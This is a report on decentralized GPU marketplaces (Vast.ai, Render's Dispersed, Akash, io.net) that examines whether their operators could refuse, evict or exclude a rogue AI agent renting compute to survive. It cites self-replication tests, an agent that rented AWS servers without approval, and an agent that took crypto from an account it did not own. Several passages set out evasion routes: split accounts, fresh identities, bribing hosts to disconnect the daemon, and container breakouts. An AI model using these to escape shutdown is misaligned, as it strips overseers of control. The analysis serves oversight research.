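# The Companies Behind Decentralized GPU Marketplaces and Their Power to Refuse Service

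## How a GPU marketplace rents out other people's machines

A GPU marketplace is an online service for renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, from owners with spare capacity. Akash Network, io.net, Vast.ai and Render Network all work this way. Their suppliers include data centres and individuals with a single gaming computer, and their customers include AI developers and 3D artists looking for something cheaper than Amazon's or Google's cloud.

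Each of the four marketplaces has an operator, a company or foundation that runs the central services, while the hosts own the machines. Supporters still often describe such marketplaces as networks that nobody can switch off. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for software agents that outlive their owners, makes the strongest version of this claim, that anyone, even a piece of code, can now buy computation "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting". What an operator can stop matters most when the customer is a rogue AI agent, a program that acts outside anyone's control and rents GPUs to keep itself running. Such an agent stops running if it loses service everywhere, whereas a human customer who loses service complains or goes elsewhere.

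### The life of a lease

Suppose a host on Vast.ai owns a machine with four Nvidia A100s, which are data-centre GPUs. The host opens a hosting account, accepts a hosting agreement, and installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and a background program that connects the machine to the marketplace. Then the host posts an offer of $2.00 per GPU per hour, open until 31 March.

Whoever keeps the list of offers already has some power. Vast.ai has more than 10,000 listings, and an ordinary search shows a small part of them, ordered by the company's ranking and some randomness. An automated check also marks machines as verified or not. Render restricts entry more, since its foundation brings hosts in as demand requires. But control over listings affects hosts directly and tenants only indirectly. When a Vast.ai host withdraws an offer, new customers can no longer rent the machine, but existing contracts continue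 to their end dates.

A tenant (a person, a firm or a software agent) needs an account before renting anything. On Vast.ai, a new customer registers an email address and adds a payment card. On Akash, the basic identity is a blockchain wallet, a set of cryptographic keys that any program can generate for itself without permission. For the many customers who would rather not handle keys, Akash offers a managed wallet, which an operator holds or funds for someone who pays by card. In *Akash*, the network's own review of 2025, Javed describes how much signing up this way has come to resemble opening an account with an ordinary cloud provider. Customers can sign in with a GitHub or Google account. Newcomers used to get $10 of trial credit with no sign-up; since September 2025 they get $100, but must put a card on file, and the system closes each trial deployment after 24 hours. Operators have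 real control over managed-wallet accounts but little over customers who generate their own wallets.

Our tenant wants two of the four A100s, which will cost $4 an hour. On Akash, the tenant puts a deposit into escrow, a blockchain account from which the host is paid as the lease runs. The lease ends when the escrow is empty. A change in October 2025 lets several parties fund one deployment, so someone other than the tenant can fill the escrow without gaining any control over the deployment. Javed lists automated funding of agents among the uses. Render accepts both cards and its own token, RENDER. According to the Render Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the network takes 5% of every completed job, uses its net card receipts to buy RENDER, and destroys the tokens. Under each of these arrangements, somebody can block payment by declining a card, ceasing to fund a managed wallet or,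 on Render, freezing tokens. The foundation has no present plan to give up the authority to freeze them.

Orchestration is the software that matches a tenant's program, called the workload, to a machine, then starts, monitors and stops the program. The four marketplaces match in different ways. A Vast.ai tenant either picks an offer at a fixed price or bids for cheaper "interruptible" time, where the highest bidder's workload runs and the others pause. On Akash, the tenant publishes a request, hosts bid for it, and the blockchain records the winning bid as a lease, which is an agreement to run one workload on one host at that price. io.net's platform assembles GPUs from different owners into clusters. On all four, the workload usually arrives as a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The host's machine downloads the container, starts it and gives the tenant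 a way to connect.

The tenant is charged from then on. On Vast.ai the price and end date are fixed for the life of the contract, so a host who raises the price raises it only for new customers. A lease can end because the tenant deletes it, the end date arrives, the money runs out or the host breaks it off. Vast.ai hosts promise not to break off a lease and lose reliability score if they do, but they can still unplug the machine. Akash gives hosts a dashboard where they can terminate problem leases. If the orchestration software accepts commands from the operator, the operator can end the lease too.

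Listings, accounts, orchestration and payments are thus the four places where an operator may hold control. How much that control is worth against a particular tenant depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can the operator refuse a new lease?
- Can it evict, that is, stop a workload that is already running?
- Can it keep the tenant from returning under another name?
- Is there a route to the same machines that avoids the operator?

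A company that closes accounts within minutes but asks newcomers only for an email address can easily evict customers but can barely exclude them. An operator might also control the website through which most customers rent, while the underlying network accepts requests from anyone who bypasses the site. Any party that can deny service in practice is a point of refusal, even if the design documents promise openness, and a marketplace may have several besides its operator.

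### Who stands behind each marketplace

| Marketplace | Main body behind it | Legal form | Others with a part in running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Vast.ai | Company | None beyond the hosts |
| io.net | io.net | Company | Internet of GPUs Foundation, which works with the company on rewards to hosts |
| Render Network | Render Network Foundation | Foundation | OTOY, the company that founded the network and runs its largest service; RenderLabs, a for-profit company formed in 2025 |
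| Akash Network | Overclock Labs | Company | Validators, the computers that decide which transactions and which software version the blockchain accepts |

It is hard to establish where these companies and foundations are incorporated. The Render Foundation, for example, describes its mandate at length but does not name its country of registration. This matters because a court's power over a company or foundation depends heavily on where it is registered and does business. The contracts that users accept are a better guide than the public descriptions.

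"Decentralized" means different things in the four cases. In all of them, the hardware has many owners. That is the only decentralized part of Vast.ai, a conventional company with its own accounts, search page and billing that rents out machines on other people's premises. io.net also has a token, which it uses to reward hosts. The company centralized its network for stability and promised to hand decisions over to its community gradually. It has also advertised resistance to censorship, claiming that no central authority is in charge, which is hard to reconcile with how it built the network.

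Render has moved payment partly onto a blockchain and puts strategic questions to its token-holders as formal proposals, but the foundation facilitates that process, and OTOY still runs the service that most artists see. Akash goes furthest, keeping requests, bids, leases and escrow on a blockchain, so matching and payment can proceed without a company's database, and upgrades need the validators' cooperation. Beyond these four, Cambridge Judge Business School counts a growing number of AI services that customers pay for, and sometimes govern, through crypto tokens, though all AI and computing tokens together make up only 1–2% of the crypto market's value. Descriptions of these networks often confuse paying by token with the separate matter of who can stop a customer's program.

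### Why a rogue agent would rent

A language model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a processor with enough memory runs it. An agent that has left its developer's servers and carries its own model therefore needs GPUs. An agent that sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet needs only a small server, but the company selling the model can refuse it. An agent that runs its own model could get GPUs by breaking into machines or by paying to use them.

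In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse what an AI system would need to fund itself indefinitely, and observe that an agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. A crypto wallet requires no legal identity, since whoever has the keys controls the funds. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that because ordinary clouds require human payment methods, agents should bid for GPUs from their own wallets, and hosts should register their hardware on a blockchain. This design is close to how Akash works.

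An agent with money can still be shut down. Qu and colleagues divide the path to independence into levels, and at the level where an agent first pays its own way, it still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to an identity. Closing either one stops the agent. It can escape that weakness only by copying itself, and copying works only if new copies start faster than others shut them down. All four questions about operators concern these two rates. Eviction raises the rate of shutdowns. Refusing new leases and keeping former tenants out lower the rate at which copies start, and a route that avoids the operator undoes much of both.

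Such an agent probably doesn't need a decentralized marketplace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in a November 2024 post, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, that illicit agents could obtain GPUs in many ways and that no decisive barrier would stop them from getting large numbers. Sellers that cater to agents have since appeared. Bankless, a crypto publication, describes Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and model access for stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) without requiring an account or a "know your customer" (KYC) check of the buyer's identity. An operator that refuses an agent therefore blocks only one of several ways to get computing power. The case is also still hypothetical. As of October, according to Sourbut (2026) in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, AI agents had carried out break-ins and broken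 out of their test environments but had not fully escaped.

The operators want software agents as customers. Javed presents Akash's roadmap as "Agent-Centric" and reads the network's 2025 figures as a sign that agents are arriving: customers created 3.1 million deployments, up from about 554,000 the year before, while the number active at year's end fell by 69%. There is reason to doubt this reading, because new leases rose by only 2%, to about 126,000. At most one deployment in 25 was matched with a machine, and most of the increase was in requests that went unfilled. The network also suffered a spam attack in March 2025.

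### Tests of agents that buy their own compute

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the steps of self-replication: obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), obtaining compute, installing a copy there, and keeping it in place. The tasks include passing the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used by financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an early result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families.

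AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracked 11 of those tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining compute and money, the part that concerns a GPU marketplace, and worse at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and judged that models would probably fail at the whole sequence in real conditions. It also scored the steps separately. If four steps are independent and each succeeds 60% of the time, all four will succeed together about 13% of the time.

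Those scores appear to be the latest AISI has published for RepliBench, and they cover models more than a year old. Newer evidence comes from other tests, which measure different things. In the May 2026 test by Air and colleagues, agents hacked into machines instead of buying them, and the newest models left a working AI system on the target far more often than models from a year earlier.

An accident the same month came closer to a purchase. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that somebody had asked to survey a small amateur network. Without asking for approval, it rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, though a server costing $5–10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894. The agent rented the machines easily, but it had its owner's account and credit, so it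 never faced the check that a rogue agent would face. Money may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that in another test, an OpenAI agent that needed to pay a transaction fee wrote a script to find accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public, and took the funds from one of them.

The most complete demonstration of the buying cycle doesn't use a language model. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet and checks it every twelve hours. If the server has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the server with the largest balance and waits to expire. If it has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time. If it can pay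 for a new server and still keep a reserve (90 days of rent by default), it rents one, installs its own code there and transfers 40% of its remaining money. The researchers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack, a marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin. With a single grant of €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 shut down.

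Renting, renewing and reproducing therefore takes a few fixed rules and a seller with a programming interface. But the seller in the experiment was a replica, with no staff to notice anything odd and refuse a sale. Every server in the fleet also came through SporeStack, so the design still depended on a central operator, although it was meant to remove the need for one. Apparently, no one has published a test of an agent on a live marketplace whose operator was trying to keep it out.

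### What one such tenant pays

Air and colleagues ran their smaller models, with 27 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the file), on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The larger one, with 122 billion, needed two H100s, a newer and usually more expensive Nvidia chip. Prices differ between hosts and change from day to day, so the $2.00 per GPU-hour in the earlier example is only a round figure. At that price, one GPU costs $48 a day and two cost $96. These daily costs would halve at $1.00 an hour and double at $4.00.

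The agent has to earn or steal that money. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. One A100 costs $336 a week at the assumed price, so the agent's earnings would have rented one for about four days.

The more the agent can deposit at once, the less often it must return to the payment system. A deposit of $100 lasts two GPUs about 25 hours. The average Akash lease in 2025 brought in $25.03 in fees, enough to rent one A100 for about half a day, though that average includes cheaper leases with no GPU. An agent that copied the seedbox fleet's 30-day reserve would need $2,880 for its two GPUs and could then go weeks without making another payment. On Akash's card-funded trial, it would need a new deployment every day regardless of its balance. Prepayment protects a tenant only against a refusal of payment, however, and where the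 operator's own software starts and stops the workload, the tenant still depends on the operator throughout the lease.

Akash customers spent $3.15 million in 2025, or about $8,600 a day. One agent at $96 a day is roughly 1% of that and could easily pass unnoticed, but ninety of them would equal the average daily spending on the whole network. The supply of GPUs would run out even sooner. Akash reported a little over 1,000 GPUs of many kinds in 2025, with about 60% in use. That leaves some 400 idle, too few for the thousands of copies that METR had in mind.

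## Vast.ai: one company runs the marketplace

Vast.ai Inc., founded in 2018, is the most conventional of the four operators. A forum post titled *Vast.ai*, apparently by someone at the company, describes it as a Delaware corporation also registered in California, and its *Data Processing Agreement* gives a Los Angeles address, so American courts can reach it easily. It advertises more than 120,000 customers and hundreds of hosts. Its servers hold the offers, accounts, rental contracts and balances. But the hosts own the machines, and the company can stop a program on one only through software that the host can remove.

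### Listings

A host needs an account separate from any it uses as a customer. *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company's page for prospective hosts, lists identity verification among the steps to a first listing. The hosting agreement requires the host to supply the hardware as advertised, use it for nothing else, keep tenants' data isolated, and continue the service until each rental contract ends.

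A host connects a machine to the marketplace by installing a background program called the daemon, which requires an install key from Vast.ai's website. The key expires after an hour, according to Rabid Mining's *Vast.AI SetUp*, an unofficial guide. Vast.ai could presumably keep a new machine off the marketplace by withholding the key, but that wouldn't affect machines that already have the daemon.

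A new machine starts out unverified. Automated checks of its health and performance can make it verified, and later faults can make it deverified, after which it appears in searches as unverified again. The checks also take account of demand, so a sound machine with an unpopular GPU may never gain verified status. Customers can still rent unverified machines if they include them in a search. The consequences of a fault vary:

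| Fault | Consequence for the machine |
|---|---|
| Restarting or going offline during a rental | Lower reliability score, which does not by itself cost the machine its verification |
| An active error, such as closed network ports, a failing disk or a GPU fault | Deverified until the fault clears, usually 1–2 hours after the repair |
| Removing GPUs or memory after listing | Deverified |
| Using the machine for mining, gaming or other personal work | Fails verification |
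| "Detected abuse or policy violations" | Deverified |
| Running a kernel (the core of the operating system) with a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | Restricted on the marketplace, and may lose verification |

Most of the listed causes of deverification are technical, but abuse is also one of them. Deverification is a mild penalty for abuse, because it hides the offer only from customers who ask for verified machines, and others can still rent it. Vast.ai can presumably delete the offer as well, since its servers hold the offers and already delete them when a host unlists a machine. Existing contracts would keep running even if it did.

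Verification on Vast.ai is not entirely automatic, although the company's documentation describes it as free of manual intervention. The same guidance tells hosts that an employee may have to inspect a repaired machine and clear the error by hand. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, which seems to be an older page, even describes verified hosts as manually tested. Staff can evidently change an individual machine's standing when they want to.

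### Accounts

Tenants can join more easily than hosts. A new customer confirms an email address and deposits at least $5, and the sign-up instructions do not call for an identity document. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, addresses and telephone numbers among the details the company may collect. Under the policy, users do not have to provide them, but some features may be unavailable if they don't.

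The checks are strictest for data centres that want the company's "secure cloud" label. Vast.ai compiles records of their ownership, identity and source of funds, and requires a recognised security certificate. It therefore knows much more about its suppliers than about its customers, which makes commercial sense because customers pay in advance while suppliers hold other people's data. Customers are told little about the suppliers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *Vast.ai*, a review for the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, that the marketplace generally shows only where a supplier is, although customers can track a data centre by its ID number.

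A Vast.ai account does not need a person to operate it. A customer can create an API key, a secret code that lets a program do anything the website allows, including renting more machines. Each rented container also comes with its own key, and *docker execution environment* explains that a workload can use this key to send commands to Vast.ai from inside the machine it is running on. An agent could therefore use the marketplace normally. But every key depends on a record in the company's database, so Vast.ai could cancel the keys to stop an agent from renting more machines while the company decided what to do about the ones already running.

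Vast.ai's rules for customers are in its terms of service. *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)* (2025), the company's index of its own web pages, describes the terms as covering acceptable use and billing. The *Privacy Policy* lists enforcing the terms as one reason for using customers' personal data and disclosing it to others. The wording of the terms would decide whether a suspended customer had a claim against the company, but it has less effect on whether Vast.ai can suspend someone in practice, because logins, keys and contracts all depend on its servers.

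### From a command to a stopped container

A tenant stops a workload by pressing a button on the website or sending the same command through the API. According to the command's reference page, *manage instance*, the message contains the number of the instance (Vast.ai's word for a rented container), the desired state ("stopped") and a token proving that the sender is authorised. The message goes to Vast.ai's server, which has to pass the instruction on to the host's machine.

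*Vast.ai Documentation* describes this second step most clearly for a reboot. Vast.ai changes the recorded status of the container, then runs stop and start commands on the host's machine through Docker, the program that manages containers. A similar command, recycle, stops and removes the container, then builds a new one. The daemon evidently carries out these instructions. Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls it the "host agent" and invites security researchers to report flaws in its code to the company, so Vast.ai also appears to maintain it.

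When Docker stops a container, its programs end and the GPU becomes available to someone else. The files stay on the disk. The tenant can request a restart, but *manage instances*, the guide for tenants, warns that another customer may have taken the GPU by then. *vastai destroy instance* describes the destroy command as irreversible. If a rogue agent runs its own model on an instance, stopping the instance halts that copy, and destroying the instance also erases the weights stored there.

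These commands are for customers, but the company doesn't need a customer's consent to stop an instance. Its system automatically stops every instance on an account that runs out of money. It also pauses an interruptible workload when somebody bids more, and it may delete an expired instance 48 hours after the contract ends. An employee who wanted to remove a customer would be using a system that already does this routinely. Vast.ai doesn't say how long a stop takes, but Docker by default gives a program ten seconds to close before killing it, so stopping an instance on a connected machine should take seconds or, at worst, a few minutes.

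### When the daemon is missing

Vast.ai depends on the daemon to stop containers because tenants usually connect straight to the host. Every machine must have a public internet address and a range of ports (numbered channels for network traffic) that lead to its containers. The company relays some connections through its own servers and could presumably cut those. But direct connections bypass Vast.ai, so the company cannot isolate those workloads by blocking their traffic. Instead, a person or program has to stop the container on the host's machine.

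If the daemon loses contact, the machine's status changes to offline. The usual cause is a power or internet failure, which cuts off the tenant too. But Docker doesn't need Vast.ai's daemon to keep a container running, so if a host blocked only that daemon, the workload would probably keep running with internet access, and Vast.ai could not stop it remotely.

A host who did this would presumably earn nothing through the marketplace, since Vast.ai doesn't charge tenants for GPU time on an offline machine. The machine's reliability score would also fall. Doing it would be worthwhile only if the tenant paid the host privately. Vast.ai has no established way for hosts to message tenants, but hosts can technically read the files on their own machines, so an agent could leave an offer in a text file. The hosting agreement forbids other uses of the hardware, and the company could drop a host who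 accepted, but it couldn't switch off the machine.

Honest hosts can also cause delays. When a customer deletes a storage volume on an offline machine, Vast.ai frees the space later through an hourly job. If evictions work similarly, a stop command for a disconnected machine would take effect some time after the machine reconnected.

An agent might also survive eviction by breaking out of its container. Containers on one machine share its kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program in a container take control of the whole machine. Stopping the container would then leave the program running. Vast.ai runs tenants in "unprivileged" containers, which have limited powers over the host's system, and it gives reports of possible breakouts the highest priority. It also restricts machines with vulnerable kernels, apparently as routine maintenance, and this helps protect its ability to evict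 tenants.

### Payments

Customers pay in advance. Stripe handles cards, and BitPay and Crypto.com handle cryptocurrency, so each of those firms can also refuse a customer. The money becomes credit on a Vast.ai account, and the company updates the balance every few seconds. At the assumed price of $2.00 per GPU-hour, the minimum deposit of $5 would pay for two A100s for 75 minutes.

When the balance reaches zero, Vast.ai stops the instances and detaches them from their GPUs. *Billing* explains that if the customer has saved a card, the company will periodically charge it to cover the debt, which protects the data from deletion. Without a card, Vast.ai destroys the instances and the stored data after a grace period, which is longer for customers who have been spending more. The data can still be copied elsewhere before then, but an agent with no other copy of itself running could not do this.

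An agent's 30-day reserve would exist only as an entry in Vast.ai's database, and the company could close the account on the first day. If the agent had paid in cryptocurrency, it could not get the unspent credit refunded.

An agent could reduce that risk by splitting its money among several accounts, so that losing any one would matter less. Customers can transfer credit to another user if they know the recipient's email address, so one funded account could supply the others. The transfers appear in the transaction history, though, so an investigator at Vast.ai could easily connect the accounts.

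### Finding a tenant to ban

There appears to be no well-documented public case of Vast.ai banning a tenant or expelling a host. Vast.ai says on its security page that it has gone six years without a major incident, but that is its own assessment and doesn't show how many accounts it has closed. Companies rarely announce individual bans, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of how often they happen, but it leaves unknown how quickly Vast.ai would act in an emergency.

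Vast.ai may take longer to find the account an agent is using than to shut it down. The company keeps a history of the IP addresses each customer connects from, and its system can retrieve a container's logs. But Vast.ai wants customers to run language models on rented GPUs and publishes tutorials on how to do it, so an agent's activity could look much like everyone else's unless the agent attacked something or failed to pay. Vast.ai would probably first hear about it from a host, a victim or the police.

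### How far Vast.ai can shut a tenant out

Vast.ai can refuse any new lease, because every rental begins with a request to its server. It can also evict a tenant quickly from any machine whose daemon is connected and working. Nearly all machines on the marketplace should meet that condition at any given moment, since hosts lose money when their machines are offline.

The company is much less able to keep the tenant from coming back. It reserves the right to compare accounts to find people using several names, and it keeps some information after an account closes. That might catch an agent that reused a card or an IP address. A more careful agent could return with a new email address, a different crypto wallet and another $5. A new instance typically starts in one to five minutes, although a large container can take an hour to download. Vast.ai can shut down copies of the agent quickly, but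 replacements might start almost as quickly unless it began checking tenants' identities, as it does with hosts.

A tenant banned from Vast.ai has no second website or public blockchain through which to reach the same machines. It would have to find hosts, one at a time, who were willing to rent to it privately and give up the income those machines earn on the marketplace.

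## Render: a foundation approves hosts and can end jobs

Render runs two services. Artists use the original network to turn 3D scenes into finished images and animation. Dispersed, which opened in December 2025, rents out GPUs for general computing, so it is the one an AI agent could use. The Render Network Foundation approves the hosts, and Dispersed's contracts allow the foundation to end any job at any time, though the software may not always be able to do so.

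### OTOY and the foundation

OTOY Inc., a graphics-software company, built the original network. According to Render Network's history, OTOY's founder Jules Urbach conceived it in 2009, the first public token sale took place in October 2017, and the service opened to the public in April 2020. In 2023 OTOY spun out the Render Foundation and, according to the foundation's FAQ, gave it stewardship of the network. OTOY kept its rendering software and still runs the website most artists use, while the foundation admits hosts, oversees their rewards and manages proposals for change. In its contracts, the foundation identifies itself as a Cayman Islands foundation company and chooses Cayman law, which would make it harder to enforce an order from a court elsewhere.

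OTOY and the Render Network Foundation remain close, but they control different things. An older guide from the foundation lists OTOY's chief operating officer, Trevor Harries-Jones, as a board member alongside two independent professional directors. OTOY has also promised to be a customer of Dispersed, for an image and video service called OTOY.ai. Artists log in with an OTOY account, so OTOY is the obvious party to ask to stop a rendering job. Tenants who run jobs on Dispersed have a contract with the foundation instead.

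### What token-holders vote on

Holders of the RENDER token vote on formal proposals, called RNPs, with one vote per token. The foundation's guide divides the main powers like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | Token-holders |
| Changing the token's economic settings | Token-holders, or the directors in an emergency |
| Spending from the foundation's main crypto account | Token-holders |
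| Activities outside the proposal process | Directors, if they don't contradict an approved proposal |
| Blocking a proposal that token-holders have approved | Directors, within two days |
| Responding to an imminent security threat | Directors, at a meeting that needs no notice and no quorum |

Under Render Network's current rules, the stages of an ordinary proposal take up to 32 days in total, not counting community discussion or the waits between stages. A moderator must first accept the idea as a candidate. Token-holders then vote on it for 72 hours, Render's own team reviews it for up to 21 days and votes internally, and token-holders vote again for six days. Finally, the directors have two days to reject it, for instance because they think it would harm the foundation's reputation. An emergency proposal can skip the first vote, but it needs the participation of 33% of all tokens instead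 of the usual 25%.

Turnout seems to be far below either figure. Token-holders approved RNP-019, the proposal that created Dispersed, with 2.9 million votes in favour and about 7,100 against (Render Network, 2025). Two distributions to Render's partners, which began in late 2021, alone totalled 158 million tokens, so a quarter of the supply must be at least about 40 million. Either a great many holders formally abstained, which counts towards turnout, or the network doesn't apply its rule as written.

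None of this makes much difference to how fast the foundation can remove a tenant. The proposals up to RNP-019 deal with matters such as token supply, support for more rendering programs and partnerships with other computing services, and none is about expelling a customer. Ending one tenant's job looks like an ordinary activity that needs no proposal, so the directors or their staff could do it without a vote. Token-holders who disagreed could vote to reverse the decision or replace the directors, but the tenant would have been offline for weeks by then.

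### Why the original network is little use to an agent

An artist on the original network uploads a scene, a file describing objects, surfaces and lights, and picks a price tier. The network then divides the work into frames and sends them to hosts. According to Render Network's *Job Assignment*, the network groups hosts into tiers by benchmark results, reputation and other attributes. Within a tier, the next frame comes from whichever job has the least computing power working on it. A host that has just finished a frame therefore tends to get another from the same job, so it doesn't have to download a new scene.

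The host's machine draws the frame with a rendering program such as OTOY's OctaneRender. The artist sees a watermarked preview and, after approving it, gets the final image. If the artist rejects the frame, the network sends it to another host.

Hosts and artists both build up reputation scores. Hosts with low scores wait longer for work, and artists with high scores can use more hosts at once. An artist who keeps rejecting frames from reliable hosts may be trying to avoid paying. According to Render Network's older documentation, the network then ends the job, quarantines it and may lower the artist's score. This is a form of automatic eviction, but it is meant to catch payment cheating, not dangerous workloads.

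Reputation also discourages people from opening new accounts to escape a bad record, because a new account starts with no history. Each artist's account is also tied to an Octane account with a software licence, though that obstacle may be weaker now that the network supports Blender, a free 3D program.

An agent would struggle to use this network even with a perfect reputation. A tenant supplies a scene, and the host's software renders it. To run a language model, the tenant would have to supply a program, load many gigabytes of weights and keep the program running while it answers requests. An agent would get only images back unless it exploited a flaw in the rendering software.

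Muhammet Altun, an artist known as MHX, also split his work between the two services. He makes a daily sculpture from Bitcoin transaction data using Houdini, a program that generates 3D geometry from rules. Dispersed's *From Render Farms to AI Compute* (2026) describes how he ran Houdini in a container on Dispersed, then rendered the frames on the original network. The whole process now takes 15 minutes instead of 35 hours on his workstation.

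### What a tenant gets on Dispersed

Dispersed accepts standard containers and promises on its website to run any workload that needs a GPU and fits in a container. It lists language models and "agentic automation" among the uses. Tenants reach the host's machine through Docker or Kubernetes, another program for managing containers.

Once somebody has set up an account, a program can rent the GPUs. A small script sends a signed request for Altun's job every day, and the job has run without intervention since 1 January 2026. At a Render conference in April, two companies showed AI agents that rent GPUs from Dispersed whenever a task comes up. One of them, an assistant called Agent1, splits each question into three jobs and runs them on different grades of GPU. These agents presumably use accounts belonging to people or companies, but a rogue agent would have to open its own account or steal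 one.

It would also need a big enough GPU. Dispersed began with consumer cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, but the smaller models that Air and colleagues tested for self-replication ran on an 80-gigabyte A100. The Render Network Foundation's *RNP-021* (2025), a proposal that token-holders later approved, added data-centre GPUs because some leading image and video models would not run on consumer machines. The draft allowed for capacity equal to 1,200 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips. Up to 100 data-centre machines would join in the ordinary way, starting with verified hosts.

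The foundation would rent the rest itself. If a customer asked for 200 H100s for a week, it would find them on the open market and pass them on. This makes the network more centralized than its description suggests. Because the foundation both buys and sells this GPU time, it could stop serving a tenant by ending its own contract with the supplier, and the supplier could also refuse. An agent that wanted a large block would have to ask the foundation, and an order of that size would be hard to overlook.

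### Who can join

A prospective host applies to a waitlist and submits a benchmark and a speed test. Applying guarantees neither a place nor any work (Render Network, *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ*). Until May 2026 the service took hosts only from the United States and Canada. It now accepts hosts from other countries, but they still have to go through the waitlist (Dispersed, 2026). Under the host terms in effect since 6 May, connecting a machine the foundation has not approved is a material breach (Dispersed, 2026). Hosts must also give their legal name, date of birth, nationality and address.

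On paper, tenants face stricter rules than at Vast.ai. The tenant terms that Dispersed (2026) issued on 21 May require a full legal name, email address, nationality and home address. Tenants must be at least 18 and keep a valid means of payment on file, normally a credit, debit or gift card. They also agree to obey sanctions and export-control laws. The foundation may ask for a government identity document or proof of address, and may suspend anyone who doesn't provide it.

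A rogue agent cannot truthfully meet these conditions, but it could invent a name and address, and a gift card might let it pay without a bank account. Its chances of getting in, or of returning after a ban, would depend mainly on how often the foundation asks for documents. If the foundation asked every tenant, a banned agent would need a forged or borrowed identity each time it returned. A new email address and another invented name might be enough if the foundation asked only when something looked wrong.

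The contracts are contradictory about whether the foundation vets hosts and tenants. In the host terms, the foundation promises reasonable efforts to carry out identity and background checks on all tenants before admitting them. In the same document, it says that neither it nor its partners claim to have vetted any tenant or run any background check, and that some tenants may be "bad actors". The tenant terms contain the same promise and disclaimer about hosts. One possible reading is that the foundation intends to check people but won't accept liability if it misses someone. Even on that reading, the contracts don't establish how many checks take place.

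### What the contracts allow the foundation to stop

The host terms allow the foundation to end a job at any time, with or without cause and without telling the host beforehand. It can do this manually or automatically through software. The foundation promises to email the tenant and to refund the money if it ended the job without cause.

The host terms define "cause" narrowly, as misconduct or poor performance by the host, such as fraud or failure to meet the security requirements. If the foundation ended a job because the tenant was a rogue agent, that would be termination without cause under the host terms, and the host would be paid for the work done so far. This helps with eviction, because a host who cooperates loses only future income from the job. The tenant terms don't define "cause", so a tenant and the foundation could disagree about whether a refund was due.

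A separate clause in Dispersed's tenant terms lets the host or the foundation suspend access immediately if it suspects that a tenant is using, or intends to use, the host's computer for anything other than a permitted job. Neither needs proof, and the tenant waives any claim for losses. The clause would clearly cover an agent that tried to break into the host's other files. It is less clear that it would cover one that quietly ran its model and paid its bills, because running a language model is a permitted job. The foundation could still cut off that agent, since the terms also let it disable anyone's access for any reason and without notice.

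A customer whose job the foundation wrongly ends has little prospect of compensation. The terms cap total liability at $1,000, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence, and send most disputes to private arbitration. The foundation could therefore act on weak evidence without risking much money, which is useful in an emergency but bad for an honest customer whose job looks unusual.

These powers are hard to reconcile with Dispersed's advertising. On its home page, Dispersed promises that decentralized routing leaves "no centralized chokehold" and that it has no interfaces that restrict use. Yet its terms allow only the foundation to match tenants with the machines, which many different people own. The terms also forbid anyone else to imitate the protocols that Dispersed's software uses to communicate.

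### Noticing a rogue tenant

Someone has to suspect an agent before the foundation can suspend it. Dispersed advertises that it does not monitor or log the systems its customers build. Its host terms make hosts responsible for monitoring tenants' access, usage patterns and activities on their machines, but forbid them to capture network traffic, keep any data from a job or try to read it.

A host could still notice that a job had been running for weeks, or that its own network was under attack. Otherwise, the first warning would probably come from a victim or the police, as at Vast.ai.

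The foundation may give any data it holds to law enforcement, government officials or other third parties to enforce the terms. In an apparent slip, the terms make disclosure depend on what the *user* believes is necessary, and the next phrase, about cooperating with legal process, repeats the mistake. It is fairly clear that they mean the foundation's belief, though a tenant's lawyer might try to exploit the wording. The foundation could hand over the name and address that the tenant gave, which might be false, and some record of payment. If the service really keeps no logs of its customers' activity, it could not supply any.

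### What the software has been shown to do

A contract can give the foundation the right to stop a program without giving it the technical ability to do so. Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators* briefly describes how hosts join the network and run jobs. A host creates an API key, installs a program called disNet and registers the machine. The machine then waits for the network to assign it jobs, which it runs in Docker containers. When a job finishes, the service automatically shuts down the container and frees the GPU.

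Tenants submit jobs through Dispersed's programming interface, which requires a cryptographic signature on each request. The service can easily refuse a new job by ignoring requests from a banned account or by not assigning them to a host.

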